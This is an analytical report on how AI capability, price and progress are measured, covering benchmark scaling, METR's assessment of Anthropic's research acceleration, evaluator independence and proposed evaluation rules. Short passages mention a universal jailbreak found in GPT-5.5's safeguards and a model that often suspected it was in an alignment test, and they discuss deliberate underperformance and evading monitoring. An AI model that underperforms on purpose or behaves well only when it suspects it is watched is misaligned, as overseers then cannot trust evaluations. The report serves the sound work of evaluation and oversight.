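Zhu's study shows what can happen when a calculation relies on the distances between models. It examines how fast the price of a given amount of AI capability fell between January 2025 and July 2026, using 21,024 list prices and capability estimates for 782 models. Those estimates come from 4,605 benchmark scores.

Chain-linking the prices of continuing models gives a fall of only 0.07 a year in the natural logarithm, or about 7%. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, and a chain of continuing products misses that improvement. Zhu therefore used a hedonic index, which estimates how price varies with quality and then tracks the price of a constant quality. In simplified form, the change in this index is

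change in average log price − β × change in average capability

Here β is the difference in log price that goes with one unit of capability. The result depends directly on how far apart the models are.

Zhu then checked the ten anchor benchmarks in an audit registered in advance. Nine of them allowed a test of whether they treated older and newer models of equal estimated capability alike, and six failed it. Contamination could produce that pattern, though it isn't proof. Zhu removed the six and estimated the scale again. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the price index often did:

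| Treatment of errors in capability | Yearly price fall, all ten anchors | Yearly price fall, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards typical values | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) |
| Average over 20 plausible values per model | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) |

The figures are falls in the logarithm of the rate, with the percentage fall in brackets. The removal lowered the logarithm by 0.51 and 0.40 in the top two rows, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The bottom row uses the treatment Zhu had chosen before the analysis, and there the fall was 0.17, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.67. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is correct, but explains that the one in the bottom row tends to understate the link between capability and price.

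This is good evidence for part of Lewis's argument. Two scales can rank models almost identically and still differ widely on how much better one model is than another. A high correlation between rankings therefore doesn't justify a claim about the size or speed of a gain.

In the row with the largest change, removing the six anchors cut the typical price difference per standard deviation of capability from 1.00 to 0.48. The estimated growth in the average capability of the models on sale changed much less, from 1.48 standard deviations with all ten anchors to 1.55 without the six. The study therefore doesn't show that estimates of AI progress are wrong by half. Other calculations may be more or less sensitive to the spacing, so each needs its own check.

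### Has progress sped up?

The claim that AI progress has accelerated depends heavily on the scale used, because it compares the size of recent gains with the size of earlier ones. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the claim on four metrics: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a metric built from several mathematics tests by applying item response theory to individual questions, and a metric built from WeirdML.

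For each metric, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI checked how well each curve predicted later models' results, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months, a test in which a curve that merely bends to fit past results does badly.

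Progress had sped up on three of the metrics. For those three, two straight lines fit best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Progress on WeirdML had not sped up, and a single line fit best.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis with four ways of selecting the data and reached broadly the same conclusions. One of the four fills in daily values between record-setting models, which guards against progress looking faster only because companies release models more often.

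What counts as acceleration depends on the scale. Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line and acceleration means a shorter doubling time. Without the logarithm, a constant doubling time would curve upwards and look like acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such conversion, so the result depends on whether a point above the bend in the line represents as much progress as a point below it. If points above the bend represented only 40% as much progress, a 2.5-fold acceleration would disappear, even though every model would keep its rank.

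Lewis gives a reason to suspect that the two metrics may share a distortion, which would make their agreement weaker support than it seems. The apparent acceleration began in 2024, when many new benchmarks appeared that tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. METR's tasks also differ in kind, since the shortest are single steps and the longer ones require many, and the trend in METR's scores bends near the point where models move from one kind to the other.

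Steeper slopes alone would not create a false acceleration. When a slope is twice as steep, the same rise in the odds of success counts as half the gain in capability. The index would be wrong only if the fit underestimated the slopes of the new tests, or if those tests measured different skills from the old ones. Lewis accepts that the evidence is far from conclusive and that the method may have adjusted for the steeper slopes correctly.

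WeirdML does not settle which explanation is right, even though it is a single test used throughout and so doesn't require joining scores from different benchmarks. Its steady trend fits both Lewis's account and Epoch AI's explanation that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers have not trained models for. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

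A more direct check would be to refit the index with several formulas and different sets of benchmarks, and see whether the bend remains. Testing old and new models on one benchmark with a very wide range of difficulty would help even more, but Epoch AI says the shortage of such benchmarks is the main limitation of its study.

Ho and colleagues found in simulations that their method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But the data were artificial, so the result doesn't show that the method could tell a real acceleration from a change in the benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was above the trend for earlier reasoning models, and Bogaart and colleagues sensibly treat it as a single data point.

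Even if the acceleration is real, the study does not establish its shape. On each metric, several of the upward-bending curves predicted later models' results nearly as well as the best one. Their forecasts differ little over the next six months but greatly over several years, so they are a weak basis for long-range predictions.

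## Can outside evaluators keep pace with developers?

Public scales such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* can include only models with public scores, and developers may use stronger models internally before any public scoring. In July 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased system, Model 2, that scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's report came out in August but covered events only up to 15 July. Outsiders can learn about such models sooner only with the developer's help.

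### What an evaluator needs

Early access to a model determines whether evaluators have an independent score ready on launch day, when most people read the comparison. It can also skew the result if only one company grants it, because that company's newest model is then compared with a rival's previous one and looks further ahead than it is.

Evaluators also need time. A multiple-choice test takes hours, but some tests of dangerous abilities involve people and take longer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a simulated biological attack in which novices work through the main steps, with and without a model. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. By the time such a trial ends, the developer may have replaced the model.

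Testing also takes a lot of computing, which developers often subsidise. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens. If one company gives more than another, an evaluator can run that company's models at higher effort settings, which gives those models an advantage.

Evaluators must also test the version that users will get. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards in general. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Anyone comparing GPT-5.5's safeguards with a rival's therefore had to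 rely on either an independent result for an earlier version or OpenAI's own account of the final one.

Finally, an evaluator must be free to publish results that a developer dislikes. Suppose two equally good models take eight tests and each leads on four. If one developer can block unfavorable results, readers may see only the four tests its model won and wrongly conclude that it is the better model, even though every published score is accurate.

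### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, for which it got unusually deep access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

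Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own scores for them and could not check how a different harness or effort setting would have changed the results.

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as in the trend that Kinniment and colleagues published later that month, they grow by about 60% during even an eleven-week study. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days after METR's assessment came out. However, METR may already have seen that model's scores, and an assessment is less likely to be out of date on publication if the evaluator can see unreleased models.

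### The index behind the estimate

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Anthropic applies Epoch AI's method to data on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and adds many internal benchmarks. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The index is also probably better at tracking Claude models over time than at ranking them against rivals, which are unlikely to have been run on many of Anthropic's private tests.

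Anthropic introduced the AECI with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and published it only as a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, uses values read off the image.

Anthropic's April estimates show how much an acceleration can depend on where the earlier period ends:

| Model at which the trend changes | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
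|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The second ratio is based on only about two months of data, from early February to early April, so a single strong model could largely determine the ratio.

METR, which had a longer recent period to work with, estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That implies the pace increased from about 15.5 points a year to about 29.

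As Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Under other assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, or 17 to 45 points a year, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

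Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. It also notes that progress at Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would inflate the ratio. If the earlier rate had been a third higher, the same recent progress would give a ratio of 1.4 instead of 1.9.

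The unreleased models helped distinguish a lasting acceleration from a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models make a lasting change more plausible, and they raised the acceleration estimate to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. Outsiders could not have distinguished the two patterns from public launches alone.

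### A threshold inside the margin of error

The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably already crossed the threshold, whereas Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

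The index cannot settle this, since 2 lies well inside its interval. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic considered it plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

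METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra argues that a large speed-up for researchers is compatible with a twofold speed-up in progress. The argument starts from

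effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods

If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, efficiency must grow more than twice as fast for the total growth rate to double. If efficiency provided between half and two-thirds of the earlier growth, it must now grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Cotra's simple model treats it as equal in importance to their labour. Labour must then rise by the square of the gain in efficiency, or 4 to 9 times. As the easier ideas run out, the figure rises to perhaps 10. The agreement with the polls is weak evidence at best, because the calculation is rough and the polls were taken by emoji vote.

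### What readers can check

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. The evaluators report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

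Readers can study the method behind the index and see its trend, including points for unreleased models. They can also compare released models' scores with outside tests and judge whether METR's range of alternative analyses is wide enough. They cannot rerun the internal benchmarks, test the unreleased models or examine METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic says the withheld details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

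The conclusion still has some value despite the redactions, because METR saw the evidence, took no payment from Anthropic and was free to publish its overall judgement. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

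The assessment also provides little evidence of whether Anthropic is ahead of its rivals. METR did not have the same access to OpenAI or Google DeepMind during those eleven weeks, so there is no comparable figure for either company.

### Government testing

Government institutes can run tests that private firms may not be able to run safely or legally, but most of these tests concern dangerous abilities. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack of 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, completing all the steps in at least one of ten attempts, according to *How good is Mythos?*

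Using the same task and number of attempts makes the comparison fairer, but ten attempts are few. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail all ten about 35% of the time. Being first to finish therefore shows that a model can do the task, but it is weak evidence that earlier models could not. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, the 95% range for its true success rate is still about 2% to 40%.

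The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared rival developers more directly in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), which tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all 19. CAISI published the results on 30 September 2025, one day after DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, so its choice of tests and models deserves the same scrutiny as a developer's.

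In June 2026, the US government told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the newsletter *AI #172*. CAISI can still inform officials, but the public cannot use unpublished results to compare models.

The AISI finding that attracted most attention in December concerned a different problem, that a model may suspect it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it breaks a rule when nobody seems to be watching. If the model suspects a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

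This matters less for capability scores. A model cannot prove a theorem just because it suspects the proof will be graded. Suspicion would distort such a score mainly if the model deliberately did worse than it could. The 96% figure does not show that it did, because it measures how often the model considered whether it was being tested, not how often this changed its behaviour.

### Developers' own indices

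Google DeepMind also has an internal capability index, but its results differed from Anthropic's. In October 2026, the company reported a steady rise without significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Kavukcuoglu nevertheless called AI's help in building new models a major factor in the company's recent gains.

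The difference between Google's steady trend and Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration may be real, but the two indices use different tests, and Anthropic's figure varies widely depending on the analysis. An outside evaluator would have to apply the same method to both companies' data to find out whether one had sped up more than the other.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, a measure that does not depend on benchmarks. This loss reflects how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. In its standard form, the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki published the trend in OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5 and suggested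 that companies agree on common limits based partly on this measure. They would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to relying on loss. Kaplan argues that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, that developers can change the figure by altering how they arrange training or format the evaluation, and that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

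The examples collected in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) support the first objection:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks below o1 and o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, with index values of 130, 133 and 140.

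These comparisons assume that Anthropic's index is the better measure of capability, which is debatable. METR's time horizons provide an outside check for one pair of models. On METR's January tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes and o3 about two hours, so the large gap between them does not depend on Anthropic's choice of tests.

Loss is even less useful for comparing companies. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A lower loss at one company doesn't show that its model predicts text better than a rival's.

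### Why training compute is a poor substitute

Outsiders have often estimated how advanced a model is from its training compute, the number of calculations used to train it, which looks more objective than any benchmark. But Kaplan says that public estimates have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

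Better methods can raise capability without a matching rise in compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations today would achieve as much as 6 × 10²⁶ did a year ago, or 36 × 10²⁶ two years ago. Two models trained a year apart with the same compute could therefore differ greatly in capability. Training compute also does not reflect the effort setting at which the finished model is run.

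METR's assessment is another example. If faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, a chart of training compute would have missed it. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but it is an input, so evaluators still have to test what models can do.

Kaplan proposes measuring overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Such figures could show changes within one company, but rivals would have to use the same definitions before anyone could compare their figures.

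### How independent are the evaluators?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the companies it assesses, and has no power that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. During the Anthropic assessment, one team member discussed a job with the company and declined its offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

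METR relies on donations rather than fees from developers, and it sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026 (METR, 2025). This removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs developers' data. It has admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

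METR lacks a regulator's authority, but its public criticism of Anthropic shows some real independence and counts against the charge that it merely approves what the company tells it. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticised a staff survey's small sample and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence.

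OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, but their agreement barred Epoch AI from disclosing this until around the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

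OpenAI had announced a score of about 25% for o3, but Epoch AI measured about 10% when it tested the released model in April 2025. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the released model differed from the announced one, the two tests covered different sets of problems, and OpenAI may have used more computation. But the undisclosed funding had made an innocent explanation harder to believe.

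In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects more broadly to relying on any evaluator's private judgement. The field has no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, so evaluators have no standard to check a company against, and other researchers need to see the evidence to develop one. Capability comparisons are further along, since evaluators can at least agree on tasks and scoring, but the AECI shows that they still disagree about the scale.

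### What rules require or propose

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess their most capable models for serious risks. They may skip the independent assessment if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator. Since the code is about risk, a company can comply without anyone comparing its model with a rival's.

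The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, promises outside testing "where appropriate". It sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Anthropic and other companies had already pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

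Anthropic has voluntarily gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to employees' and named the security group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and hold no equity in the companies they evaluate. Using several evaluators could make it harder for Anthropic to ignore any one of them, though each still needs Anthropic's permission to work there.

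*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would make outside testing compulsory. It would require risk assessments and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR's assessment took 78 days, so the wait would allow about one such study.

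Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Large developers could indeed afford compulsory evaluations more easily than new competitors. A law limited to the most capable models would reduce that burden, but regulators would need a reliable way to decide which models qualify. A threshold based on training compute alone could miss some highly capable models, as Anthropic's own figures show.

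Gyges's objection also applies to the proposal. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that governments place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. A law could protect AI evaluators in a similar way by guaranteeing their access and letting them report to a regulator. But without a right to publish, they could inform the regulator while the public still compared models using the developers' figures.

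## Which rules would keep comparisons reliable from month to month?

A reliable comparison starts with a plan that evaluators write before seeing any results. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from AI institutes in nine countries and the EU, calls this preregistration. Evaluators agree on the experiments, and even draft the report, before they start working with the model. They then can't pick whichever rival models or settings produce the largest lead.

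### A procedure in seven steps

1. Fix a cut-off date for rivals. The evaluator tests the leading models that were public two weeks before publication, for example, and lists any later ones as untested. This rules out stale baselines and stops the evaluator from choosing rivals by their scores. The drawback is that the table may lack the strongest rival on the day it comes out.
2. Freeze the benchmark version, including the answer key and the grader, so that every model takes the same test. Any error that turns up during the run then stays in the scores until the next version. The International Network recommends version numbers that distinguish a redesign from a smaller adjustment or a bug fix.
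3. Run all the models in the same period. Hosting software and harnesses change over time, and scores from different months may reflect those changes. The evaluator has to pay for rivals' runs instead of copying their published scores for free.
4. Report a standard setup and the setup that each developer recommends. Readers can then see whether a lead depends on the harness. This doubles the number of runs.
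5. When the benchmark changes, run bridge models on both versions to show how far the revision itself moved the scores. One strong and one weaker model are the minimum, because a revision often affects them differently. This step costs extra runs and works only while the older models are still available.
6. Publish the uncertainty of each gap, along with the number of attempts and the result on each task. This keeps readers from mistaking a chance lead for a real one. Repeated attempts cost more, and many leads will turn out to be inconclusive.
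7. Date every later correction and keep the original figures. Otherwise, two people may quote different scores from the same page without knowing why. Someone has to maintain the page long after the launch.

Tuning a setup for each model is difficult on a small benchmark. The International Network advises evaluators to tune on tasks that don't count toward the final score, and suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning as a starting point. On a benchmark with 132 tasks, that would leave only 26 to 40 for the final score. If a model solved half of them, its score would have a standard error of 8 to 10 percentage points. It would be better to tune on a similar benchmark or use the setup the developer recommends.

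### An invented launch

Suppose an evaluator plans to publish results for a new model, A, on 24 March, with a cut-off date of 10 March. The best public rival at the cut-off is model B. Model C comes out on 14 March. On 31 March, the benchmark's makers replace version 1 with version 2. Each version has 132 tasks.

The evaluator publishes the version 1 scores on 24 March and adds the version 2 scores in an update dated 14 April:

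| Model | Version 1, standard setup | Version 1, developer's setup | Version 2, standard setup | Version 2, developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 64% | 44% | 49% |
| B | 50% | 53% | 33% | 36% |
| C | not tested | not tested | 47% | 50% |

The March table supports the claim that A is better than B on these tasks. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for A's 10-point lead in the standard setup is about 2 to 18 points. The table doesn't support calling A the best public model, because the evaluator had not tested C, which was already public.

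In the April update, A still leads B in both setups, so the claim that A beats B holds. C is ahead of A by 3 points in one setup and 1 point in the other, but the margin of error is more than 8 points, so the evaluator cannot rank A and C. A headline calling A the best model available would therefore have lost its support within three weeks.

A and B are also the bridge models. In the standard setup, their scores fell by 16 and 17 points although neither model had changed, so version 2 is harder. A reader who saw only A's 60% from March and C's 47% from April would wrongly conclude that C was far behind.

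### What a re-run costs

FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks, and Artificial Analysis gives each model three attempts at each. At an assumed $10 an attempt, one run costs

132 × 3 × $10 = $3,960

or about $4,000 a model. The assumed price is close to the $10.04 per task that Claude Opus 5.5 cost on the October Intelligence Index at maximum effort. At GPT-6.1 Sol's $1.27, the run would cost about $500.

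The hypothetical launch needs four runs in March and six in April, which would cost about $40,000 at $10 an attempt. That is a small expense for a company launching a frontier model but a large one for a university group.

Long agent tasks cost far more. One ARC-AGI-3 evaluation cost more than $20,000 for each of two leading models. FrontierMath Erdős allows $300 for each of its 68 problems, so evaluating one model could cost up to $20,400. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) estimate that reproducing the runs in their public collection of results would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They consider this estimate conservative because it leaves out agent tasks, repeated runs and failed attempts, which could multiply the cost many times over.

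Timing people is expensive too. METR's January suite contained 26 tasks of eight hours or more for which it had only estimated times. If those estimates are right, having three people complete each task would take at least 624 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is more than $62,000, not counting failed attempts. But evaluators need to time each task only once, whereas they must pay for new runs with every new model.

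Evaluators can save money by testing in stages. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, developers may start with part of a large benchmark and run the rest only if a model scores close to a level of concern. An evaluator comparing rival models could likewise run the full benchmark only when their partial scores are close, provided it sets the rule in advance.

### Fixed rounds: MLPerf

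MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, already compares competing computer systems in fixed rounds, although it measures how fast they run AI models, not how capable the models are. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, a working group writes the benchmark and submission rules, provides reference software and publishes results about every six months.

Large companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel take part in MLPerf Inference, but so do smaller entrants. The September 2025 round included a team from the University of Florida and one individual, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025).

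MLPerf has a closed category, which restricts what submitters may change, and an open one, which gives them more freedom. These roughly correspond to a standard setup and one chosen by the developer. The labels can still leave readers unsure which results they can compare. For example, AMD entered some 2025 results in the open category but said they met all the closed category's requirements.

The evidence that fixed rounds improve comparisons is mixed. All results in a round are published together and use the same benchmark version, which removes two common distortions. But after the MLPerf round of 1 April 2026, Nvidia, AMD and Intel each claimed top places. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, the results were only partly comparable because the companies chose different systems, models and scenarios. A small set of tests that every company had to enter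 would have addressed this better than a shared deadline.

Published rules make it easier to check results. *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) gives step-by-step instructions for repeating AMD's tests. Such instructions are useful even before anyone outside the company has followed them, because a company that publishes them is more likely to be caught if its figures are wrong.

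### Government guidance

The US standards agency NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI systems. The guide covers how to choose a benchmark, run the evaluation and report the results.

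NIST's draft guide recommends settings that allow comparison between models, error ranges for scores, and claims that go no further than the test supports (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). It also warns that internet access can let models look up the answers. Public comment closed on 31 March. NIST's list of updates from CAISI, the centre responsible (since renamed CAISSI), shows no final version, so the guide is probably still a draft.

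Evaluators don't have to report whether they follow the draft, so it is hard to tell how many do. The clearest sign of its influence is that the International Network based its own guide on the draft. NIST (2026) had already said that the network's preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's work. This shows that government institutes broadly agree on good practice, but not that developers have changed their launch tables.

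Under the network's guide, evaluators may tailor prompts and settings to each model when they want to measure its best performance, but they should score every model's outputs the same way. The guide doesn't cover agent tasks or the interpretation of results, two of the hardest parts of current comparisons, though the network says many of the guide's practices also apply to agents. Leaving out agent tasks is a serious gap because models can use tools in six of the nine tests in the October Intelligence Index, and those six carry 70% of the weight.

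Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft should also require repeated runs. It cites a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task and more than 500 benchmark runs in total. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability, which includes consistency of results, improved only slightly.

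An average score can hide this difference. Suppose two models each score 70%. One always solves the same 70% of the tasks, and the other has a 70% chance of solving any task. If each model attempts every task five times, the first succeeds every time on 70% of the tasks, but the second does so on only about 17% (0.7⁵). A company that wants to automate a job would find the first model far more useful, because the company could learn which tasks to give to someone else.

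The study is good evidence that repeated runs reveal differences a single run misses. It does not test whether following NIST's draft makes comparisons more accurate, which would be hard to test without a separate measure of which model is better.

### A shared format for results

Even a careful evaluation is hard to use later if nobody recorded its settings. *Every Eval Ever* is a shared file format and public database meant to prevent this. Each record includes who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score means. It can also include the model's answer to each question.

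By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The results came in 31 reporting formats, many of which left out basic information. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of the entries did not identify the platform that ran the model. When they gave each format equal weight, an average of only 23% of entries stated the temperature.

Missing settings can hide large differences. LLaMA 65B, an older model, scored 63.7 on MMLU in one evaluation and 48.8 in another because the two used different harnesses. The database keeps both results and records the difference between them.

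Batzner and colleagues also used the format to compare official results with their own re-runs of three models on 14 tests. On one test, the official record for the Pythia models contained empty answers, which scored zero, while the new runs produced text and scored slightly higher. On another, the old and new runs used different questions despite following the same recipe. The format therefore helps people find discrepancies, but it does not always show what caused them.

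Contributors cannot alter a record once the database has accepted it. They add a correction or a retraction instead, so anyone can still see what an earlier comparison relied on. They can also link a score on the model-sharing site Hugging Face to its full record, as EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains. But participation is voluntary and the format accepts incomplete records, which makes old results easier to collect but lets developers keep leaving out the settings readers need.

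### When old models disappear

Bridge models can link two benchmark versions only if someone can still run the models. When a developer withdraws a closed model, its old scores remain, but nobody outside the company can test it on new tasks. This was one reason METR re-estimated only some of its earlier models in January.

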